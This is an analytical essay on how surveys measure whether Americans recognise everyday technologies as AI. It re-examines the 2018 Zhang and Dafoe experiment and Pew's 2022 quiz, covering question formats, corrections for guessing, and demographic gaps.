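# Which everyday technologies people think use AI, and why their definitions matter for research on attitudes to AI

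## What counts as AI, and how surveys ask about it

Surveys since at least 2018 have found that many Americans do not recognise everyday uses of artificial intelligence (AI) as AI. A woman might check a map app before driving to work, rely on a spam filter to keep junk out of her inbox, and pick a film from her streaming service's recommendations, yet tell a pollster that she never uses AI. Most specialists would say she uses it every day. She may still be sincere and fairly well informed if she uses the term only for robots or for chatbots such as ChatGPT.

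Surveys about AI ask people what they know about it, whether they use it and whether they trust it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, containing 1,872 questions. The vast majority of these studies concern US adults, and many assume that respondents are familiar with AI. But every answer depends on the referent, the thing a respondent has in mind when asked about "AI". The referent depends on the respondent's lay definition, which is what a person without technical training takes the word to mean. If someone uses AI but doesn't think of it as AI, a researcher may misclassify her as a non-user, which makes any comparison of users with non-users less accurate.

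### What everyday products learn from data

The spam filter is the simplest case. People label many emails "spam" or "not spam", and the software finds which features tend to go with each label. It then sorts new mail by those patterns, so nobody has to write a rule for each trick that spammers use. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use the spam filter to explain supervised learning, which is learning from examples that people have labelled.

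Some film recommenders learn from what their users watched, abandoned and rated. If people who finish one film tend to finish another, the system ranks the second film higher for anyone who has just seen the first. Other recommendations, such as a list of the week's most-watched films, require only counting. As the European Commission points out, developers can build recommenders with or without AI, so people cannot tell from the name alone whether a product uses it.

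To build a machine translation system, developers train a model on millions of sentences paired with human translations. The model learns which wording in one language corresponds to which in the other, based on the surrounding words. Older systems used dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote by hand.

A virtual assistant has more than one component that is trained on data. Speech recognition, which turns sound into words, is trained on recordings. Another component identifies the speaker's request. In newer assistants, this is often a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. If the request is to set a kitchen timer, ordinary software sets it.

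A self-driving car has to identify pedestrians, lanes and other vehicles, predict what they will do in the next few seconds, and steer or brake accordingly. It learns to identify them from labelled images, and developers can improve its driving by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts to a reward signal. The woman's map app mixes programmed and learned methods. Finding the shortest route is a search problem that programmers solved decades ago with explicit instructions, while a model trained on past journeys can forecast traffic on that route.

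Specialists usually call all of these AI because much of their behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules written by a programmer. The US Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), which contains the federal statutory definition of AI, also classes machine learning as an application of AI. Specialists use the term partly for historical reasons too. Speech recognition, computer vision and language processing developed as branches of AI research, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definition of AI many governments have borrowed, still lists them under the term. Specialists disagree about borderline cases.

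### Three definitions and a thermostat

A programmable thermostat is a borderline case. Its owner enters a schedule, such as 20°C from 7 a.m. and 16°C from 11 p.m., and the device measures the room temperature and switches the boiler on or off to match.

The US Code defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives" and so influence a real or virtual environment. Under the second sentence of the definition, AI systems also perceive their environment, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. A thermostat seems to meet the first part, because the owner sets the objective and the machine determines when the boiler fires to warm the room. But a strict reader would exclude a thermostat that only compares a reading with a number, because it has no real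 model of its environment.

Survey researchers often prefer a shorter definition. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *General attitudes toward AI*, told their American respondents that AI means "computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence", and that it can do so without explicit human instructions. The thermostat probably doesn't count as AI under this definition, since it follows explicit instructions and turning down the heating at bedtime takes little intelligence. But the definition leaves respondents to judge which tasks require human intelligence, and their judgments will differ.

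The current international definition, from the OECD, describes an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, text, a suggestion or a decision. The European Union's AI Act has nearly the same wording. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission treats the capacity to infer as indispensable and excludes systems that run solely on rules people wrote. The guidelines do not mention thermostats, but by that reasoning a thermostat that follows a set schedule is not AI, because the owner wrote the schedule and the manufacturer wrote the switching rule. A thermostat that learned the household's habits and how fast the house warms up would be much more likely to count. It would still depend on the method, because the Commission also excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can match, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature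 from last week's average.

So the thermostat is arguably AI under the first sentence of the American statute, probably not under the survey definition, and not under the European reading of the international one. The European reading is less clear-cut than the thermostat example suggests. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although doctors encoded their knowledge by hand, but excludes a chess program that searches through moves with a hand-written scoring rule. When the Commission first published guidelines in February 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), that they left the definition unclear. The Commission itself holds that no exhaustive list of what is and is not an AI system is possible. This is awkward for anyone who wants to score the public's answers, because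 a scored survey needs at least a short list of what is and is not AI.

In the United States, even the term "artificial intelligence" is now unsettled. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace it with "super intelligence". Existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Some agencies were still using "AI" in early December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so an American who hears the new term from a pollster could reasonably think of either a government chatbot or a machine more intelligent than any human.

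### The AI effect

People also tend to stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace, which is known as the AI effect. Zhang and Dafoe trace the idea to the 2004 edition of Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. A task seems to require intelligence until machines do it routinely, and then it starts to look like mere computing. A definition based on what "usually requires" human intelligence is prone to this drift, because fewer tasks fit it as machines improve.

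Regulators, like ordinary users, can stop counting familiar technologies as AI. Chess was once a showpiece of AI research, but the European Commission now gives one kind of chess program as an example of a system that isn't AI. The Commission also suggests that long-established use can be a sign that a system only does basic data processing.

However, it is easy to overuse the AI effect to explain survey answers. A respondent may say that spam filters do not use AI because she once thought of them as AI and no longer does, or because she never knew that they learn from examples. In a single survey, her answer would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly over several years, or at least check separately what they know about the product. Zhang and Dafoe offer the effect only as one possible explanation of their results,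 alongside inattentive respondents and lack of awareness.

### The kinds of question

A familiarity measure is a survey score meant to show how much a person has heard about, knows about or has used AI. Researchers base these scores on quite different questions, and the woman with the map app would score high on some and low on others.

A recognition question asks whether a named product or service uses AI. Zhang and Dafoe used a select-all question, which asks respondents to tick every item on a list that applies. Researchers then score the ticks against an answer key, their own list of which products count as using AI. The score measures how closely respondents agree with the researchers about what counts as AI. It is noisy, because an empty box can mean "no", "I don't know" or "I didn't read that far", and on a list where every item uses AI, someone who ticks everything without reading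 gets full marks. Some pollsters instead ask people to rate their own ability to recognise AI. In a 2023 British survey by the Office for National Statistics, which Dreksler and colleagues cite, 17% said they could often or always tell when they were using AI, and 33% said hardly ever or never. Those figures measure confidence, because nobody checked the answers against actual products.

The question "How much have you heard about AI?" measures people's exposure to the term and to public discussion of it. In August 2023, 33% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot and 56% a little. After a year of news about chatbots, a respondent might well say "a lot" and still say that she never uses AI. Her answers are consistent if she takes "AI" to mean chatbots in both questions.

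When surveys ask how often people interact with AI, the answers depend on what respondents count as AI as well as on what they do. In a YouGov poll of March 2024, 22% of US respondents said they used AI tools at least weekly. Far more Americans than that use a search engine or an email account with a spam filter every week, so most respondents probably had a narrower definition of AI in mind. The wording may have encouraged this, since few people would call a spam filter a "tool" that they "use".

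In open-ended association, respondents say in their own words what comes to mind when they hear "AI", or how they would explain it, and coders then sort the replies. This format gives the most direct view of what respondents mean by "AI", which helps in interpreting results from the other formats. However, it captures what is most prominent in a person's mind, which can be much narrower than everything she would count as AI on reflection. A respondent who writes "ChatGPT" might agree a minute later that her map app uses AI as well.

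A knowledge quiz asks questions with right and wrong answers about how AI systems work or where companies use them, so it tests what people know rather than how well informed they feel. Dreksler and colleagues note that few surveys do this and that most ask respondents to rate their own knowledge, which even self-described experts can misjudge. A quiz made up of recognition questions measures knowledge accurately only if its answer key is correct.

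Any of these questions can come with a primer, a short definition or set of examples of AI that respondents see first. Before asking whether people supported the development of AI, Zhang and Dafoe showed them the definition above and five applications chosen at random from a list of 14 that included translation and disease diagnosis. They gave no definition for the recognition question because they wanted to see how people understood the term unaided. That was a sensible choice, but respondents may have had different things in mind by "AI" when they answered the two questions.

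### Trust, support and concern

Psychologists commonly define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) quotes a much-cited definition for AI, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Some philosophers reply that we can trust only people and that we merely rely on machines, as we do on a chair. They may be right about the concept, but surveys record how people treat AI systems, and there is evidence that people find "I trust the AI" natural to say and "I trust the moon" odd.

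Everett and colleagues distinguish trust from perceived trustworthiness and trusting behaviour. Perceived trustworthiness is a judgement about the system ("Is ChatGPT reliable?"), trust is the attitude towards relying on it ("Do you trust ChatGPT?"), and trusting behaviour is what a person does, such as following its advice or handing it a task. Many questionnaires mix the judgement with the attitude. Behaviour can differ from both. In one cross-cultural study, for example, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. Trust also has a performance side (does it work?) and a moral side (is it honest, does it mean well?), and a person can trust a system in one way but not the other.

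People's trust in AI varies with the system. In a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI, which produces text or images. Everett and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask "Trust which AI to do what?" instead of "Do people trust AI?"

Support is a view about what society should do. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about developing AI further, 41% of Americans were in favour, 22% were against and 28% took neither side. A person can support more research but refuse to rely on any current system. Excitement and concern are feelings about the future. In August 2023, 52% of US adults told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 38% in December 2022. Some people may worry because they expect the technology to work, for instance if they fear for their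 jobs, so concern is a poor measure of distrust. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no study that had systematically compared answers across such general measures of attitude, including trust, so for now a result about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

If a survey asks the woman with the map app whether she trusts AI, she may say no because she is thinking of chatbots. The next morning she will still follow the app's directions down an unfamiliar road. Her answer is consistent with her behavior because the two concern different systems, but a researcher who combines it with her earlier answer that she "never" uses AI will record her as a non-user who distrusts AI.

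## A 2018 experiment on which of ten products use AI

Zhang and Dafoe asked their recognition question in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, so the answers are dated. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the full report of the survey, they call their findings "more suggestive than conclusive" and advise readers to interpret them with caution. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults, picked 2,000 who matched the population on gender, age, race and education, and weighted the answers (*Appendix A*).

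Each of the 2,000 respondents saw one of four terms, chosen at random: artificial intelligence (AI), automation, machine learning or robotics. They then ticked which of ten technologies, "if any", they thought use it. The researchers did not define any of the terms. However, 573 respondents had been asked at the start of the survey about "harmful consequences of artificial intelligence" as a global risk, which may have led them to think of AI as something more dramatic than film recommendations.

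Zhang and Dafoe counted all ten technologies as using AI or machine learning. The percentages below come from their Appendix B. Each column shows the responses of a separate group of about 500 people.

| Technology | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots | 63.6 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| Virtual assistants (Siri, Alexa) | 62.9 | 66.8 | 59.1 | 45.3 |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56.4 | 68.2 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
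| Smart speakers (Amazon Echo) | 55.5 | 60.8 | 46.7 | 35.6 |
| Autonomous drones | 53.5 | 65.0 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Industrial robots | 40.1 | 64.7 | 37.4 | 68.0 |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36.2 | 43.7 | 35.4 | 21.0 |
| Google Search | 35.6 | 52.1 | 45.4 | 22.1 |
| Google Translate | 29.5 | 45.1 | 33.4 | 20.3 |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 27.7 | 45.1 | 38.0 | 17.8 |

In the AI group, five products got more than half of the possible ticks: social robots (64%), virtual assistants (63%), driverless cars (56%), smart speakers (55%) and autonomous drones (54% in the report's text, 53.5% in its appendix). Photo tagging, Google Search, Google Translate, recommendations and industrial robots all fell well short of half, though the text doesn't list industrial robots in either category. With groups of this size, each figure has a margin of error of at least four points, so the gap between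 social robots and virtual assistants could easily be chance, while the gap between social robots and recommendations is far too big to be.

Some of the "errors" are debatable. A factory arm that repeats a programmed movement would not count as AI under the European Commission's interpretation of the term, so a respondent who left industrial robots blank may have had a good reason. Virtual assistants and smart speakers are also nearly the same thing. The survey's example of a virtual assistant was Alexa, and its example of a smart speaker was the Amazon Echo, through which people talk to Alexa. Yet smart speakers scored 7 points lower than virtual assistants in the AI group and 12 points lower in the machine learning group. Perhaps some people reasonably thought of the speaker as only a box with a microphone, but the gap shows how much a score can depend on the label.

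### Testing whether the word matters

For each product, Zhang and Dafoe used an F-test to check whether the term changed the answers. The test compares how much the share of ticks varies between the four groups with how much it would vary by chance. If the term made no difference, F would be around 1. Because running ten tests makes a false positive more likely, they also applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by ten.

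Nine products passed easily, as they report in *Appendix C*. The F-values ran from 9 for driverless cars to 56 for industrial robots, all with p-values below 0.001. Social robots were the exception, with an F of 1.05 and a p-value of 0.37: about six in ten people ticked them whichever term they saw. (The choice between "AI" and "robots" made no detectable difference when the same survey asked whether these technologies need careful management.)

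The tests establish only that at least one term produced different answers from the others. For virtual assistants, most of the difference comes from "robotics", at 45%, while the other three terms lie between 59% and 67%. The authors' summary in the appendix goes further, saying that respondents think all four technologies are used in nine of the products, but only 18% of the robotics group ticked recommendations.

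The differences between columns are still the experiment's most informative result. YouGov assigned the terms at random, so the four groups should have been about equally attentive and well informed about Google Search. Yet 52% of those asked about automation said Google Search uses it, compared with only 36% of those asked about AI. The gap for recommendations was similar, at 17 points. So part of the low score for "AI" comes from what people take the term to mean.

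Google Search and recommendations each scored about ten points higher when respondents were asked about "machine learning" than when they were asked about "AI", a gap that would rarely arise by chance in groups of 500. This is odd because specialists usually treat machine learning as a part of AI, so anything that uses machine learning uses AI too. Respondents may not have known the term. In a 2017 survey that Zhang and Dafoe cite, only 9% of the British public had heard of it. An American who had never heard the phrase could still work out that a machine that keeps suggesting westerns has learned something about her, without thinking of it as intelligent.

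### What an empty box means

*General attitudes toward AI* says that a majority "assume" that Google Search and the other low-scoring services do not use AI. Zhang (2021) repeats the claim in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field. The data do not quite support it. About 64% of the AI group left the box for Google Search empty, but nobody in the survey said that Google Search does not use AI.

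Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) point out in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* that a respondent may leave a box empty without meaning "no". The 2018 question also lacked a "don't know" option, although almost every other question in the survey had one. Respondents could tick "none of the above", the closest option to an explicit "no", but Zhang and Dafoe treated even that as a sign of non-response when they analysed respondents' attention.

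The format probably lowers the numbers as well. Smyth and colleagues gave students at Washington State University the same questions either as a list to tick or as a series of yes-or-no items. Over 16 comparisons, students chose an average of 4.1 items from the lists and 5.0 when they had to answer each one. Students who spent longer than average on a list ticked 5.6 items, against 3.7 for the rest, which suggests that many of the quicker students stopped once they felt they had ticked enough.

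Unsure people may answer "yes" to yes/no questions to be agreeable, which would inflate the higher figure. To check, Smyth and colleagues added a "don't know" or "neutral" option to two of their questions. The added option did not reduce "yes" answers, and on one question it mostly replaced "no" answers. If the same holds for questions about technology, many of the boxes left empty in 2018 were left by people who had no opinion.

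Pew's researchers found a similar effect among American adults in the same summer as the AI survey. Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, asked 4,581 people about misfortunes such as losing a job or being overcharged by a mechanic. Yes/no questions produced figures 8 points higher on average than select-all questions, but the ranking of the items hardly changed. Pew has since avoided select-all questions in its online surveys when it can.

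*Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, however, found no difference between the two formats when both appeared as grids. Figures were higher only when people answered separate yes/no questions one at a time, so the layout may matter more than the yes and no buttons. Either way, people can easily skip items in a list of ten boxes on one screen.

### Was it inattention?

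Zhang and Dafoe offer three explanations for the low scores, and inattention is the only one they test. They used the time each person took over the whole survey as a rough measure of attention. The median was 13 minutes. For the AI group, their regression comes to:

items ticked = 3.58 + 0.14 × minutes taken − 0.14 × distance from 13 minutes

For someone who finished in 5 minutes, which is 8 minutes from the median, the prediction is 3.58 + 0.70 − 1.12, or about 3.2 ticks. At the median of 13 minutes, the last term is zero and the prediction rises to 5.4. At 30 minutes the prediction is still 5.4 (3.58 + 4.20 − 2.38), because the two 0.14 coefficients cancel out above the median.

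The authors define inattention as spending too little or too much time on the survey, but this arithmetic supports only the "too little" part. The flat stretch above 13 minutes is probably partly an artefact. The mean completion time was 105 minutes, so some people must have left the survey open for many hours. Participants could tick only zero to ten boxes, so a straight line fitted across such a wide range of times will be nearly level and could easily miss a real dip among people who took 25 minutes.

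This is also only a correlation. People who rush through a survey may be less interested in technology and know less about it. If so, they left boxes unticked partly because they were rushing and partly because they didn't know the products use AI.

Even if the whole relationship between time taken and number of ticks were causal, haste would explain few of the empty boxes. Summing the AI column shows that people ticked an average of 4.6 of the ten products. The regression implies that this average would have been 5.4 if everyone had taken at least 13 minutes, so almost half the boxes would still have been empty.

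In the robotics group, only 68% of respondents ticked industrial robots, though it takes no knowledge of technology to see that industrial robots use robotics. No product did noticeably better under any term. Zhang and Dafoe found that faster respondents were also more likely to make this kind of slip. They estimated from a regression that a respondent in the robotics group who took 5 minutes ticked about 0.7 of the two items with "robots" in the name, compared with about 1.65 for one who took 13 minutes.

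Suppose, then, that roughly 68% is the most any item could get, because about a third of people who would say "yes" if asked directly don't tick the box. Dividing the AI figures by 0.68 gives 53% for photo tagging, 52% for Google Search, 43% for Google Translate and 41% for recommendations. Adding the 8 points from Lau and Kennedy instead gives 44% for photo tagging and Google Search. Both corrections are crude, since the first assumes that people overlook obvious and obscure products equally often, and the second uses a number from questions about personal misfortunes. But the first puts Google Search above half and the second puts it below, so it is unclear whether most Americans in 2018 would have said that Google Search doesn't use AI.

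The ranking is more reliable. Each respondent saw the products in a random order, so people who stopped reading halfway down would have missed social robots as often as recommendations. Hurried respondents might have ticked only the most obvious products, which would widen the gaps, but haste wouldn't explain why a social robot is a more obvious case of AI than Netflix.

### Ignorance, the AI effect or a narrow definition

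The second explanation is that people did not know these services use AI. The authors' evidence for this is indirect. Besides the British figure on machine learning, they cite a 2017 poll in which nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI, and a European survey in which fewer than half of respondents had heard, read or seen anything about it in the past year. These figures measure familiarity with the terms, not knowledge of which services use AI, and they come from different people than those in the experiment.

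The survey data allow a better test of whether ignorance was the main cause. Of the 2,000 respondents, 735 had some education or experience in computing, and if ignorance were the main cause, they should have ticked clearly more boxes than everyone else. The published regressions for this question leave out computing background, although the data are public and anyone could add it.

Ignorance surely plays some part, since few people have reason to know how Facebook suggests names for the people in photos. But it doesn't easily explain why some respondents would say that Google Search uses "machine learning" or "automation" but not "AI".

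The AI effect, the third explanation, fits about half of the table. The four online services with low scores were all in daily use by 2018, while most Americans had only read about driverless cars, social robots and autonomous drones. Virtual assistants fit poorly, since Siri was nearly seven years old and on many phones, yet it scored as high as the social robots. Industrial robots are hard to place because they were long established but rarely seen by anyone outside a factory. A single survey also cannot show that anybody ever stopped thinking of Google Search as AI.

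Zhang later put more weight on a different pattern, which was that respondents were more likely to apply the AI label to products that interact socially with people, such as virtual assistants and social robots, than to Google Translate or Google Search. This accounts for Siri, but not for driverless cars and drones, which more than half of respondents ticked even though they don't interact socially. Perhaps people in 2018 counted machines as AI if they either talked or steered themselves. That would fit the top five products and most of the rest, but with only ten products, it is easy to find a rule that fits.

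A narrow definition of this kind is a fourth explanation. In a single survey it looks like the AI effect, because in both cases a person may know how a product works and still not call it AI. Unlike the AI effect, it doesn't require that the person's definition was once wider. The gaps between the columns suggest that narrow definitions explain part of the result, but they don't show whether those definitions shrank or were always narrow.

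### A design that could tell them apart

Suppose the woman who picks films from her streaming service's recommendations had left that box empty. To find out why, researchers would need to ask about each product separately, with "yes", "no" and "don't know" as the options. They would also include an easy item whose name gives the answer, like the industrial robots in the robotics group, and a few products that clearly do not use AI. If she skipped the box out of haste, she would probably get the easy item wrong too, or say "yes" once she had to answer.

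Next, without using the term "AI", researchers would ask her whether the service chooses films by learning from what other viewers watched. If she doesn't know, that is probably why she said "no". Researchers could test this by explaining the method to a random half of the sample and checking whether more of that half say "yes". If she already knows that the service learns from viewers and still says "no", the reason is how she defines AI. To find out whether that definition had narrowed as the product became familiar, researchers would need to interview people repeatedly, starting while a product is still new.

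In June 2021, Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues asked 4,006 people in eight European countries a similar select-all question (*Artificial Intelligence across Europe*, 2023). About half ticked recommendations and search engines, but 33% also ticked calculators and 26% ticked text editors, which the researchers had included as products where AI plays a more limited role. The share who ticked calculators was larger than the share of Americans who had ticked Netflix three years earlier. Some people evidently tick products because they think anything digital might be AI, and researchers who list only products that use AI would count those ticks as knowledge.

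### Whether anyone has repeated it

No one appears to have asked a new sample of Americans the same question about the same ten products. The European survey is the closest in format, but it cannot serve as a follow-up because its respondents read a definition of AI first and chose products that "may contain" AI components, which is a looser criterion than "uses". The rise in recommendations from 28% to about half is therefore very weak evidence of whether public awareness grew between 2018 and 2021.

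The Pew Research Center (2023) covered some similar products in a December 2022 quiz, but as multiple-choice questions with a "Not sure" option.

Zhang suggested in 2021 that the AI effect might fade as existing uses such as facial recognition and large language models became more prominent in the news, but the experiment has not been repeated to check this. A repeat today would be hard to compare with the original because Google Search now shows AI-written summaries above its links. A person who ticks Google Search in 2026 may be thinking of the summaries rather than the ranking of results, which still uses AI and which the 2018 respondents overlooked.

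## The Pew quiz on six everyday uses of AI

In December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Pew Research Center quizzed 11,004 US adults on where people encounter AI in daily life. Respondents answered six multiple-choice questions rather than ticking items on a list. Each question had one answer that Pew counted as correct, three wrong options and "not sure". The email question, for example, asked which of four features uses AI: marking a message as read, sending it at a scheduled time, sorting messages by date, or categorising a message as spam. About half (51%) picked the spam option, the lowest share of correct answers on any of the six questions.

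Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023) report the scores in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*. The shares of wrong and "not sure" answers in the table below come from the questionnaire that the Pew Research Center published with the results. All figures are percentages, and the last column adjusts for guessing, as explained below.

| Topic | Keyed answer | Correct | Wrong | Not sure | Adjusted |
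|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health products | Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68 | 10 | 22 | 65 |
| Customer service | A chatbot that answers questions immediately | 65 | 14 | 20 | 60 |
| Online shopping | Recommendations based on previous purchases | 64 | 15 | 20 | 59 |
| Home devices | A camera that alerts the owner to an unrecognised person | 62 | 16 | 21 | 57 |
| Music | A playlist recommendation | 57 | 22 | 21 | 50 |
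| Email | Categorising an email as spam | 51 | 22 | 27 | 44 |

The mean score was 3.7 out of 6. Thirty percent of respondents got all six questions right, 38% got three to five, and 31% got two or fewer. If getting one question right were unrelated to getting the others right, only about 5% would have had perfect scores. That estimate comes from multiplying together the percentages who answered each question correctly.

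People who got one question right tended to get the others right too. Kennedy and colleagues measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions are related and normally runs from 0 to 1. The quiz scored 0.83, and they conclude that the six questions measure a single underlying trait, which they call awareness of AI in daily life. But part of that trait may be willingness to answer. Someone who chooses "not sure" whenever they have doubts will probably do so on several questions, and will score low even if they half-know the answers.

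The quiz was also fairly easy. Kennedy and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty on a scale where zero means that an average respondent has an even chance of getting it right. All six questions were easier than that, ranging from −0.57 for fitness trackers to −0.02 for spam. The quiz therefore distinguishes best between people of slightly below-average awareness. Kennedy and colleagues call a perfect score "high" awareness, but it could come from an engineer or from someone who picked the most computerised option each time.

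### Correcting for guessing

Some of the 51% who chose the spam filter must have guessed. The usual correction assumes that people who don't know the answer either admit it or pick blindly among the four options. A blind guesser is right one time in four and wrong three times in four, so for every three wrong answers there should be one lucky right answer:

share who knew = correct share − (wrong share ÷ 3)

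In the email question, 5% chose marking a message as read, 13% chose scheduled sending and 4% chose sorting by date, so 22% answered incorrectly. If wrong answers were guesses and guesses were spread evenly across the four options, about a third as many people, or 7%, guessed the right answer. That lowers the estimate of those who knew it from 51% to 44%.

The wrong answers don't look much like blind guesses, though. Blind guessers would have chosen each option about equally often, but about three times as many people chose scheduled sending as either of the other wrong options. If blind guessing accounts for only 4 points on each option, and the other 9% who chose scheduled sending really believed it uses AI, then only 4 points of the correct answers were luck, and 47% knew. If those 9% were instead choosing at random between scheduled sending and the spam filter, then about another 9% did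 the same and happened to be right, and only 38% knew. The published results don't show which of these is closest, but the plausible range is mostly below half.

The correction barely changes the fitness tracker figure because only 10% of respondents chose a wrong option. But the wrong options may have been too weak to attract more people. They were an under-the-tongue thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. Someone with no idea how a fitness tracker works could still get the question right by ruling out the thermometer and the test, and the formula would count most of these correct answers as knowledge.

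### Education, age and sex

Scores differed widely by education. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got all six questions right and the mean score was 4.7. Among those with a high school diploma or less, 14% got all six right and the mean was 2.7. Income shows almost the same pattern, as expected since people with more education tend to earn more. All six answers were right for 52% of upper-income adults and 15% of lower-income adults.

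People aged 65 and over averaged 3.0 correct answers, compared with 4.1 for those aged 30 to 49 and 3.9 for those under 30. The difference between the two younger groups could be due to chance. Age mattered most for particular products, such as chatbots and playlists. Among adults under 30, 75% got the chatbot question right and 65% the playlist question, compared with 45% and 39% of those 65 and over. Older people may have had less experience with chatbots and streaming services. If so, the age gap partly reflects Pew's choice of products, and it might have been smaller in a quiz about fraud alerts on bank cards.

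Self-ratings in Britain follow a similar pattern. In the 2023 Office for National Statistics survey, 55% of people aged 70 and over said they could hardly ever or never recognise when they were using AI, as did 39% of people without a degree. But older and less educated people might also be more modest about their ability with technology, so these self-ratings only weakly support the American result.

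Men averaged 4.0 and women 3.3, and 38% of men got a perfect score compared with 23% of women. This gap is harder to interpret because women were more likely to choose "not sure" on every question, a pattern that Kennedy and colleagues note is also common in tests of scientific and political knowledge. "Not sure" always scores zero, while a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. The share of perfect scores is especially sensitive to this because a single "not sure" rules one out.

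Correcting for guessing would only partly solve the problem. The report doesn't give wrong answers separately for men and women, but an invented example that roughly matches the overall totals shows why:

| | Right | Wrong | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Women | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Men and women gave the same number of wrong answers, so the correction lowers both means by a third of a point and the gap stays at 0.7. But women may have had partial knowledge on the extra questions they marked "not sure". If they had answered those questions and got half of them right, the gap would have shrunk to 0.35.

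At the other extreme, suppose men never chose "not sure" and women never chose a wrong option. Men would then have two wrong answers each and, by the formula, about 0.67 lucky guesses, so luck would explain nearly the whole gap in scores. Real respondents were surely somewhere in between, so I think there is a real gap in knowledge, but it is smaller than the gap in scores. To measure it, Pew would have to remove the "not sure" option for a random half of the sample, or ask people who choose it for their best guess.

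### Why 64% in 2022 but 28% in 2018?

In the 2018 experiment, 28% of the people asked about AI ticked Netflix or Amazon recommendations. In Pew's quiz, four and a half years later, 64% chose product recommendations. The quiz also used a different format and wording, so these figures don't establish that public recognition more than doubled.

The difference in format probably explains much of the gap between the 2018 and 2022 figures. People who skipped a box in 2018 counted as not recognising the product, whereas people who guessed in 2022 could be right by chance. The crude adjustment for skipped boxes raised the 2018 figure to about 41%, and the correction for guessing lowers the 2022 figure to 59%. Together, these adjustments halve the gap from 36 points to 18.

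Neither adjustment deals with the more basic difference that respondents could judge each product on its own in 2018 but had to choose the best of four options in 2022. In the shopping question, the alternatives to product recommendations were stored account information, records of previous purchases and reviews by other customers. Someone who doubts that recommendations are really AI might still choose them because the other options are worse.

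This also affects the ranking. In 2018 virtual assistants were 35 points ahead of recommendations, but in 2022 chatbots were only one point ahead. People may have come to see the two as equally good examples of AI, but a simpler explanation is that respondents to Pew's quiz never had to choose between chatbots and recommendations, only between chatbots, feedback forms and a page of frequently asked questions. For the same reason, the top score for fitness trackers doesn't mean that Americans thought of them as AI more readily than chatbots.

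The 2022 wording also gave respondents more help. The 2018 survey named two companies, while Pew described recommendations "based on previous purchases", which hints at how the system works. Pew also included a primer before the first AI question, which said that AI is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. The 2018 survey did not define the term. In the 2018 experiment, asking about "machine learning" instead of "AI" raised the figure for recommendations by about 10 points, so the mention of learning in Pew's primer may well have raised the 2022 figure. An effect of that size would account for more than half of the remaining 18 points, although nobody tested the primer separately.

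That leaves perhaps 8 points for changes between 2018 and 2022, as Americans had more time to hear about recommendation algorithms. Some of those points could come from differences between the samples, since YouGov matched its 2018 sample to the population, while Pew recruits its panel by randomly selecting home addresses. These figures are too rough to rule out a larger change over time, or none. To measure the effect of time, researchers would need to ask the same question in both years. To measure the effect of format, they would need to give the two versions to random halves of one sample in the same week. Neither comparison appears to exist for these products.

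### What the answer key leaves out

Whether a fitness tracker uses AI depends on the tracker. A basic one might count a step whenever its motion sensor's reading passes a set threshold, and record sleep whenever the wearer lies still for long enough. Under the European Commission's interpretation, this isn't AI because it follows rules that people wrote. A more advanced tracker might estimate sleep stages with a model trained on recordings from a sleep laboratory, and most specialists would call that AI. Under Pew's answer key, both count as AI. A respondent who knows that her own tracker is basic could have a good reason to choose "not sure" but would get no credit for it.

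Customer-service chatbots were just as mixed in 2022. Many matched keywords in a customer's question to scripted replies, which is enough to give immediate answers. The camera question is also ambiguous. Kennedy and colleagues describe the device as a camera that recognises faces, but respondents read about an alert for "an unrecognized person at the door", which someone could reasonably take to mean any stranger who sets off a motion sensor.

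Pew's wrong options are mostly less open to dispute. One was programming a home thermostat to change the temperature at certain times, which doesn't meet the survey and European definitions of AI described earlier. Even so, 8% chose it, making it the most popular wrong answer to the question about home devices. Some of them may have been thinking of a thermostat that learns its owner's habits.

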